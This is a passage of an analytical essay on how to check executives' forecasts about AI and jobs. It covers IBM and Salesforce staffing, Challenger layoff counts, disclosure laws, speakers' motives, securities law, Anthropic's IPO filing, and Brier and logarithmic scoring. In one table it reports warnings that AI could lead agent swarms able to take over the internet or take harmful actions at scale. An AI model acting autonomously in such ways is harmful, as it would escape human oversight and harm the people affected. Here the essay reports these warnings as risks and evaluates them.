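Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, made a much more specific forecast. In an interview that Bloomberg published on May 1, 2023, he discussed some 26,000 employees who don't deal with customers, such as those in human resources. He said he could "easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" over five years. That is about 7,800 jobs by the start of May 2028. "Could easily see" is a hedge, though it expresses more confidence than "could" alone. Krishna expected part of the reduction to come from leaving vacancies unfilled, so a count of layoffs alone would miss that part.

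By late 2025, halfway through the five years, chatbots had replaced several hundred human resources roles at IBM, according to Particle News' *Report Tallies 55,000 US Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025* (2025). Even 500 roles would be only 6 percent of the 7,800. The total could be higher, because AI may also have replaced people in other back-office departments. The human resources figure comes from a brief news summary, which is weak evidence.

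IBM's annual reports don't help much in checking the forecast. They put its workforce at 288,300 at the end of 2022 and 270,300 at the end of 2024. That fall of 18,000 is more than twice the size of the forecast, but it covers consultants, engineers and salespeople as well as the back office. IBM could have lost 18,000 people elsewhere and kept every back-office job, or cut all 7,800 and offset those cuts in the total by hiring programmers. To check the forecast, we need IBM to disclose how many of the 26,000 roles remain and whether it moved any of them to contractors.

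The annual reports are more useful for checking Krishna's next claim. In May 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that IBM's total employment had "actually gone up", because savings from AI had paid for hiring in areas such as programming and sales. IBM's year-end headcount fell. He may have meant a shorter period or a different group of employees, but anyone who repeats the remark as evidence that AI creates jobs should first find out which he meant.

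Particle News also links the chatbots in human resources to IBM's plan, announced in late 2025, to cut a "low single-digit percentage" of its workforce. One percent of IBM's workforce is about 2,700 people, far more than the several hundred human resources roles, so IBM must have had other reasons for most of the cut.

### Salesforce and customer support

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said of the company's customer support staff that he had already "reduced it from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" because AI agents meant he needed fewer people. He was speaking in a podcast interview released around the start of September 2025. Particle News summarised this by saying Salesforce had "ended about 4,000 support jobs".

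Many readers took that to mean 4,000 layoffs, but Salesforce said it had stopped filling vacancies for support engineers and moved hundreds of employees into sales and other teams. A person who moves from support to sales counts towards Benioff's 4,000 but still works at Salesforce. The company hasn't given a full breakdown of how many moved, resigned or lost their jobs.

Total headcount doesn't show the breakdown. Salesforce had 76,453 employees at the end of January 2025, so 4,000 is about 5 percent of the company, and hiring elsewhere could easily offset it. In December 2024, Benioff said he planned to hire 2,000 people to sell AI products.

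Particle News reports that AI was handling up to half of the workload, which roughly fits a 44 percent cut in staff and gives some support to the idea that AI took over the work. But even without AI, Salesforce would have needed fewer support staff if customers raised fewer problems or contractors took on more of them. To show whether AI caused the cut, Salesforce, like Klarna, would need to publish how many cases people and AI each resolved and how many outside agents it paid for. Until then, we have only Benioff's word for the reduction in support staff and its cause.

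### How layoffs come to be attributed to AI

Companies rarely cut jobs for one reason. A firm may have hired too many people, lost customers and bought an AI system in the same year. If its announcement mentions all three, a reporter may focus on AI because it is the newest part of the story, and a list of "AI layoffs" may then include every job the firm cut.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce, and in October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Particle News lists them among cuts that employers explicitly linked to automation. But Jassy told investors that month that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and attributed it to culture. Someone who relied on the list would have concluded that his June forecast was coming true, despite his own explanation of the cuts.

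Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. When employers cited AI for 21,490 job cuts in April 2026, Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles", as CME Group (2026) reported. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres, AI is in one sense the reason for the cuts, but the decision is not evidence that AI can do those people's work.

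### What the Challenger figures count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of American layoffs. By its count, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts they announced, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). The firm has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

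Even the 2026 figure equals less than 0.1 percent of employed Americans. While cuts attributed to AI rose, total announced cuts fell 41 percent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that drop came from the end of a wave of federal government cuts in 2025, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs either way.

CFO Dive explains that the firm compiles its count from sources such as public statements and government filings. The firm records the reason employers give and doesn't verify it. According to CME Group's *US*, a guide to economic data for traders, the count also doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, or cuts planned for next month from those planned years ahead, and it leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches. It could easily miss a long hiring freeze like Klarna's, even at an American company.

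Challenger's count of job cuts for November 2026 probably includes several years of planned reductions at one company, Procter & Gamble. That month the household goods maker said it would shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Consumer goods makers announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and the total for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. If Challenger recorded the company's cuts under AI, they could make up most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month.

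A few large announcements like this one make the monthly figures vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May, a record and 40 percent of the month's total. In October there were 1,265. AI's ability to replace people doesn't change that much in five months, so a checker should use totals for a year or more.

Announced cuts also don't show the net change in employment. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, while total employment fell by only 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The numbers differ because other employers were hiring and some of the announced cuts will happen later or never.

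People also make errors when they copy the figures. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) calculated that the 21,490 cuts in April were 24.3 percent of all cuts, not the 26 percent that Challenger had stated. But it had used a total of 88,387 instead of the correct 83,387, which gives 26 percent.

### Overstating and understating AI's role

A company that cuts staff because sales are poor has a reason to credit AI instead, since efficiency sounds better than weakness. The best evidence that this happens is indirect. Klarna credited AI for a decline in staff that was well under way before its AI assistant existed, though it also named other causes. A report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a member of the US House of Representatives, cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95 percent of corporate AI pilots never got past testing. If that was typical, many firms that blamed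 AI for layoffs in 2025 can't have had a system in place to do the work. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this argument is weaker for layoffs in late 2026.

The growth in the 2025 count also suggests that companies changed their explanations for job cuts faster than they changed how they worked. Employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI in the first half of the year, but by December the total was 54,836. A few large announcements explain part of the increase, but AI could not plausibly have improved enough in six months to multiply its effect on layoffs by 700.

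But the low starting figure may have been an undercount. Employers attributed about 20,000 other cuts in the first half of 2025 to technology more broadly. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive he suspected that some of these were AI cuts labelled "technological update", and that some companies avoided mentioning AI because they "don't want press on it". If he is right, part of the later rise came from companies becoming more open about AI.

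Nobody knows which error is larger. Tech Jack Solutions mentions another count, with a broader definition, that attributed about 48 percent of cuts in early 2026 to AI, roughly twice Challenger's share. Because the definition alone can double the result, neither figure is enough to determine whether an executive's forecast about AI and jobs was right. The counts are more useful for finding companies to investigate individually through their annual reports.

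### Rules on disclosing AI-related layoffs

The law could improve this evidence by requiring employers to state the cause of a layoff in an official document. The main federal layoff notice law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, generally those affecting 50 or more people at one site. It doesn't require them to say whether AI was a cause.

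New York went further in March 2025 by adding a question to its own layoff notice form about whether automation or AI had contributed to the job cuts. In the first months, no employer answered yes. AI may have been causing few large layoffs in the state, or companies may have been more willing to credit AI in front of investors than on a government form. Tech Jack Solutions also cites a Connecticut law on disclosing AI's effects on the workforce.

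A form that covers only layoffs would have recorded little of what happened in the three cases above. Klarna shrank mostly by attrition, IBM planned to leave vacancies unfilled, and Salesforce moved some of its support staff to other teams. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would capture more of these changes. It would make large companies report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many positions they had decided not to fill.

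Employers would still decide which of those changes AI had caused. But they would have to apply one definition every quarter, and a checker could compare their answers with what their chief executives had told interviewers. If the bill hasn't passed by the time the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

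## Weighing the speaker's interests and legal exposure

An executive who makes a forecast about AI usually has something to sell, as people often point out. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than they think, because the same executive could often have gained from the opposite forecast.

### What a bold forecast can gain and cost

The largest gain from such predictions is investment. In November 2026 Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, and few people would pay that price unless they expected AI to do a great deal of valuable work. The company needs them to be right because it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo. Mills (2026) points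 out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of these agreements require minimum payments even if demand is weak.

Those commitments give Anthropic's leaders a motive to make bold forecasts, but they are also some evidence that the leaders believe what they predict. A company that privately expected little from AI would have no reason to promise to spend so much on computers. This evidence is weaker because much of the money at risk belongs to investors.

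Bold forecasts can also bring in customers and staff. A prediction that AI will soon do most legal work also serves as advertising to law firms, and it may attract researchers who want to work on something important. If lawmakers respond by requiring licences or expensive safety tests, a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival. When a company shapes rules to its own advantage in this way, critics call it regulatory capture.

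Predictions can provoke public anger and stricter regulation, and the speaker can lose trust if the forecast fails. Anthropic told investors that its executives' statements had attracted criticism from influential politicians. The company could face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the company also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

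These are possible consequences, and the most serious penalty so far had a different cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Amodei's job forecasts may have harmed Anthropic much less than that dispute.

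### Huang's reassurance and Amodei's warning

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known executive on the other side. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, about two weeks after Axios published Amodei's job-loss forecast, Huang told reporters that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. He accused Amodei of portraying AI as so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang expected AI to change everyone's job, but the next month he told CNN that higher productivity would lead to job losses only if the world ran out of ideas.

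Huang has a reason to reassure people about jobs. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and voters who fear unemployment may demand limits on data centres. But he also has a reason to predict mass job losses, since companies might buy more chips if they expected AI to replace expensive workers.

Amodei, too, could gain from either kind of forecast. A warning may give him influence over regulation and a reputation for candour, while a reassuring forecast would calm customers and voters. In May 2025 he urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk (quoted by Lichtenberg), but a year later he sounded much more hopeful. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has also been reassuring. A cynic could explain all of these statements by Anthropic's commercial interests, so we can't use those interests to decide which statement to believe.

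### Are the warnings marketing?

Huang is one of several people who think Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The accusation came up again in June 2026. On June 1, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft of its share filing to the regulator (Anthropic, 2026). Within days it published an essay arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. A stock analyst who posts as Serenity took the essay to mean that everyone else should stop and let Anthropic stay ahead, according to 龙's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from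 runaway AI*, makes a milder version of the point, that AI's enormous risk and potential are "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point because it courts businesses by emphasising safety.

In the same Wallstreetcn article, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replies that it is a mistake to treat an AI company as a single person. It has the marketing staff and lawyers of a trillion-dollar business, researchers who want to build the next model, and some people who are sincerely worried about the future. On this view, the marketing staff can make use of a sincere warning. Amodei has defended his sincerity, and on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 he called Huang's account of his views an "outrageous lie". His denial is weak evidence by itself, since he would presumably deny the account whether or not it was true.

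The share filing is a better test of the marketing theory because Anthropic wrote it for investors. If the company expected fear to attract them, it should have emphasized the danger there. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company instead plays down the danger and tries to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". This is modest evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect fear to sell shares, though it could still expect fear to win over regulators or cautious customers.

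### What a motive proves

An example can show how much it matters if the critics are right and an executive makes a forecast mainly because it is profitable. A reader might initially give the forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true.

A reader might start by giving a forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true. The reader thinks an independent expert would make this forecast 60 percent of the time if it were going to come true, and 10 percent if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, hearing it from the expert raises the chance to 60 percent. An executive who profits from the forecast might make it 90 percent of the time if it were going to come true, and 70 percent if it weren't. Hearing it from the executive raises the chance only to about 24 percent. If the executive would make the forecast no matter what, the chance stays at 20 percent.

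It does not fall below 20 percent in any of these cases. A motive can make a forecast worthless as evidence, but the reader should count it as evidence that the prediction is false only if they think executives are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. That could happen if, for instance, companies with failing products made the boldest claims, but the reader would need evidence for it.

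A speaker's motive is a reason to look for better evidence, such as payroll records or tests of AI on real work. It also makes admissions against their own interest more informative, such as Anthropic's June 2026 figure for the share of its code that Claude wrote, which was lower than the figure its leaders had been giving.

### Sincere executives can be overconfident

Executives are often badly overconfident even when they have nothing to sell. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) studied a long-running survey of American finance chiefs. Each gave a range for the stock market's return over the next year, setting the low and high figures so that they saw a one-in-ten chance of the return falling below the range and a one-in-ten chance of it landing above. The actual return should have fallen within the range 80 percent of the time, but across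 more than 13,300 forecasts it did so 36 percent of the time.

The researchers didn't publish individual answers, so the finance chiefs had no audience to impress, yet their ranges were still too narrow. Those who were overconfident about the stock market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies' prospects, which makes it more plausible that they are overconfident about other subjects too.

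The result suggests widening the range of dates an executive predicts. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, a range that contains the outcome 36 percent of the time must be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80 percent of the time. Widening Mustafa Suleyman's "12 to 18 months" by that factor would give roughly 7 to 23 months, which ends in January 2028 instead of August 2027. This is only an illustration, because Suleyman gave no probability, the stock market is unusually hard to predict, and the head of an AI company knows more about forthcoming systems than a finance chief knows about next year's share prices. The study isn't evidence that AI will arrive later than executives expect. The outcome can fall on either side of a range that is too narrow, and the wider range here starts earlier as well as ending later.

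For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and found that those the media sought out most tended to be less accurate. He argued that journalists like confident speakers who apply one big idea to everything, and that such people forecast worse than those who draw on many ideas and change their minds.

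That explanation applies only partly to executives. The media selects pundits for their confidence, but reporters interview Amodei and Huang because they run important companies. Reporters still choose which of the executives' statements to put in headlines, and they have reason to prefer bold ones. Executives can also bring about some of what they predict, whereas Tetlock's experts mostly could not. His finding is a good reason not to give a forecast extra credit for the speaker's fame, but it does little to justify dismissing the forecast on that basis.

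### How American securities law treats forecasts

The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a more direct reason to be accurate. Investors in the United States can sue a company or its executives if a false or misleading statement caused them to lose money on its shares. Forecasts are much harder to sue over than statements about the present. In a typical case, the court has to settle these questions:

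1. **Was the statement about the present or the future?** "Our AI handles two-thirds of customer chats" can be false on the day an executive says it. "Our AI will handle all of them by 2028" can't be, unless it implies something false about the present.
2. **Was it definite enough to matter?** Courts dismiss claims over vague praise, such as "our technology is revolutionary", on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Lawyers call this puffery.
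3. **Does the safe harbour protect it?** Congress created this protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, so that companies could publish forecasts without fearing a lawsuit every time they were wrong. It protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. It also protects a forecast if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. In an interview, the speaker can point to warnings in a written document.
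4. **Did the speaker mislead investors, and did that cause their loss?** For a statement that nothing protects, investors usually still have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless.

The safe harbour applies to lawsuits by investors but not to enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public.

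General forecasts about work carry little legal risk. When Jim Farley said that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers, he wasn't describing Ford's finances, and a shareholder would struggle to show that the remark had affected Ford's share price. Even a small error about last quarter's sales could carry much more legal risk.

### The lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving

A shareholder lawsuit against Tesla shows how much legal protection forecasts get. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted for years that its cars would soon drive themselves. The shareholders argued that he and the company had misled them about how well the technology worked and how soon it would be ready. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She found that statements about future plans and timing were protected as forward-looking,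 and that some of the vaguer claims were too general for investors to rely on. For other statements, she found that the shareholders hadn't set out enough facts to show that the statements were false or that Musk knew it.

The judge was deciding whether the shareholders had a valid legal claim, so the dismissal doesn't show that Musk's predictions were accurate. Their accuracy depends on whether the cars could drive themselves by the date he gave. A prediction that misses its date is wrong even if the speaker was honest and the law protects the statement.

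Tesla's customers have got further by challenging a claim about the present. From 2016, Tesla advertised that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. The claim was about equipment already in the car, though nobody could fully test it until the software existed. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin, of the same court, allowed a group of California buyers to sue together over it. She didn't decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers relied on consumer law, which has different rules from securities law. Still, saying that a car already has the necessary hardware commits an executive to more than predicting that it will drive itself next year, and this difference is useful when deciding which statements to check first.

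### Enforcement over false AI claims

Regulators have also focused on companies that misdescribed the AI they already had, a practice often called AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

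Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases using AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million on false claims. The prosecutors alleged that the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

Each case depended on what AI was doing at the time, so investigators could compare the claim with company records. None concerned a prediction that AI would replace workers in general. Klarna's statement that its assistant was doing the work of 700 agents is closer to the claims regulators pursue than Amodei's unemployment forecast is, although nobody has shown that Klarna's statement was false.

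### Amodei's interviews and Anthropic's share filing

Readers can compare what Anthropic's leaders say freely with what the company writes under legal liability in the filing for its first public share sale. Once such a filing takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue the company over an important falsehood or misleading omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The legal safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover a first share sale, but courts can still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, and they generally accept an honest opinion with a reasonable basis. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to add warnings and to avoid dates and probabilities.

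The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words by Mills' count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. That length is weaker evidence of AI's danger than it may seem, because a company can list a risk without predicting it. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words in its own filing, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that sprawling lists of risks are common.

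The wording is more revealing than the length.

| Subject | What Anthropic's leaders said publicly | What Anthropic wrote in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeding up AI research | Jack Clark, June 2026: AI could build its own successors within two years, or sooner | Early November 2026: the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
| Jobs | Dario Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with 10 to 20 percent unemployment, in one to five years | Job displacement as something that could harm Anthropic's business |
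| AI acting on its own | Amodei, September 2026: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | "There is a risk" that AI systems take harmful actions at scale |
| Human extinction | Amodei: a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | "Concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company |

The filing is vaguer on the last three subjects. Ortutay pairs Amodei's September warning with the filing's language about autonomous systems, but the passage she quotes contains no date. Nolan reports Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's corresponding sentence in full. That sentence attributes the concern to people inside the company as well as to outside researchers and regulators, but includes no probability.

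The lack of an unemployment forecast in Anthropic's share filing is very weak evidence that Amodei has abandoned his forecast or exaggerated it in interviews. Lawyers would remove a precise forecast from a share filing even if everyone at the company believed it, because precise forecasts are easier to sue over. Chakravorti complains that the filing presents harms such as job displacement only as possible costs to Anthropic, but the law largely requires this of a risk section, which exists to tell investors how they might lose money. Unemployment of 15 percent would concern investors mainly if it led to new taxes, restrictions or fewer customers.

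On AI-accelerated progress, however, the filing is more definite than many of the interviews. In Anthropic's safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" is a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. Rijo reports that on November 2, a week after the first version of the filing, the company added that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met it. Legal liability can push a company towards disclosure, because omitting an important development can mislead investors as much as a false statement can.

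That announcement that the threshold had been met is partly a forecast, because Anthropic's policy allows it to count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has measured. The company said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic also has interests on both sides of this subject. Extra safety rules could slow it down, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, so investors may welcome the news.

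Liability hasn't made Anthropic's grandest claims any easier to check. The company wrote in the filing that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than electricity or the internet. The sentence has no deadline, and "transform" could mean almost anything. A court would probably treat it as opinion or puffery, and a checker would have to invent most of the forecast to write a fair resolution criterion for it. Amodei's unemployment forecast is far easier to test, although he made it in an interview, where he had less to lose by being wrong. The filing is more useful for facts about the company, such as the share of its code that Claude writes.

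## Scoring a forecast against what others expected

A forecaster whose prediction comes true may only have said what everyone else already believed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of someone who correctly predicts every sunrise, a perfect record that should impress nobody. Its solution is to compare forecasters with one another on the same questions.

Some executive forecasts only repeat what most people already expect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, reports that 64 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5 percent expect more. An executive who says only that AI will reduce the number of jobs agrees with most of the public and deserves little credit if that happens. The forecast is somewhat bolder when compared with the views of AI experts, since only 39 percent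 of them expect fewer jobs.

Counting misses can also mislead. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance, everyone else gives it 5 percent, and it happens. All of them would count as wrong in a simple tally of hits and misses, even though the first forecaster gave the event six times the probability that the others did.

### The scoring formulas

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

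Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

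Logarithmic score = log₂(p) if the event happened, or log₂(1 − p) if it didn't

A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. If the logarithm is base 2, the score is measured in bits, and a forecaster who beats another by one bit gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did.

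The skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier or logarithmic score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose an executive privately thinks an event is 65 percent likely. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.23 if she says 65 percent, 0.25 if she says 50 percent, and 0.35 if she says 100 percent. Counting hits gives her no such reason to be honest, because forecasts of 65 percent and 100 percent both count as hits if the event happens.

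The two scores differ most when someone is extremely confident and wrong. A wrong forecast made with 99 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of −6.6 bits. At 99.9999 percent, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score falls to −19.9 bits. At 100 percent, the logarithmic score is minus infinity, and the speaker's average stays there however accurate later forecasts are. That is harsh for an offhand remark, so the Brier score is usually the better choice when the checker has to guess the probability from the speaker's words.

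### Amodei against a more doubtful rival

Dario Amodei gave no probability when he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated one in his Redwood Research post. He reasoned that the range implies a median of about four and a half months, and that Amodei therefore probably thought the event about 65 percent likely within six months.

The forecast missed on the generous reading, which counts only merged code at Anthropic. Amodei's Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42, while a rival who had said 25 percent would score 0.06. Their logarithmic scores are −1.5 and −0.4 bits, so the rival's is better by about 1.1 bits.

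That rival is imaginary, but Greenblatt would probably have said something similar. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, which implies a probability just under 30 percent. He had predicted that the forecast would fail, but he estimated his lead after the deadline, when people can easily remember being more doubtful than they were.

The skill score, with the rival as the baseline, is −5.8, but a skill score from one forecast means little. The rival's score was close to zero, and dividing by it inflates any difference. The gap in bits is more informative. It means the rival gave the actual outcome a little over twice the probability that Amodei did. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now favour the rival by about 68 to 32, a modest change. Five independent results like this one would bring the odds to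 about 98 to 2.

Amodei would have won by 1.4 bits if the forecast had come true. It probably did come true under the interpretation he has defended since, that some teams at Anthropic had reached 90 percent. The choice of interpretation therefore changes the result by about 2.5 bits, far more than any plausible choice of formula would.

### Turning words into probabilities

Greenblatt's 65 percent is also open to dispute, since what Amodei said was "I think we'll be there". The rival's lead depends on how much confidence those words expressed.

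| Probability behind Amodei's words | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Lead of a rival who said 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.56 | −2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 65% | 0.42 | −1.5 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.7 bits | 0.3 bits |

If Amodei's statement meant a 40 percent probability, he expected the event not to happen by the deadline, and the rival's lead would shrink by more than two-thirds. That is a strained reading of "I think we'll be there", but people differ this much in the probabilities they attach to such phrases.

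Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's intelligence estimates, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that in 1951 his office had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was alarmed to learn that a State Department official had understood something much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

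Kent wanted analysts to use a fixed scale on which "probable", "likely" and "we believe" all meant about 75 percent, give or take 12 points. Amodei's "I think" is close to "we believe", so his forecast would be about 75 percent on Kent's scale, slightly above Greenblatt's figure. Kent reserved "may", "might" and "could" for things an analyst thought possible but couldn't give odds for. That is a good reason not to score Amodei's weaker forecast, that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year.

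Later research found the same spread among ordinary readers. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for a 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review* and found that "real possibility" could mean anything from about 20 to 80 percent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues had 223 volunteers read sentences from a United Nations climate report, which used "very likely" to mean a chance above 90 percent. The volunteers gave figures closer to 50 percent than the report intended, even when they could see its definitions. Listeners may therefore think a confident executive is less sure than the executive meant to sound.

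A checker who has to guess the figure should score the forecast at both ends of a plausible range. If the rival scores better at both ends, as it does here at 40 and 75 percent, the exact figure affects only the size of its lead.

### The 421 forecasters of 2025

Comparing an executive's forecast with what others expected requires forecasts that people wrote down at the time. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed people about what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because the participants already shared much of the executives' outlook, their forecasts are a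 demanding baseline for an AI executive but a poor guide to what the public expected.

Most of the questions required a number instead of a probability. A skill score can still be calculated from the size of the errors. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the error of someone who expected no change.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill against "no change" |
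|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
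| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% or 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 or −6.9 |

The forecasters beat a forecast of "no change" on every question except the last, where "no change" was much closer. Some who expected a big rise in public concern thought AI's effects on jobs would alarm people.

The skill score also depends on the starting value. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-Bench score from 55 to 71.7 percent at about the time the survey opened, and the organisers updated the figure only several weeks later. The forecasters' skill on that question is 0.73 if measured from 55 percent and 0.23 if measured from 71.7 percent. A checker should use the latest figure the forecaster could have known.

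The revenue result is the most relevant to executives. The companies earned nearly twice what the participants expected, even though the participants were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that a current figure with threefold growth would still have given only $19.2 billion. An executive who had predicted $30 billion in late 2024 would deserve a great deal of credit, even though the prediction would have sounded like a sales pitch at the time.

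The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

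### Expert panels, company staff and the public

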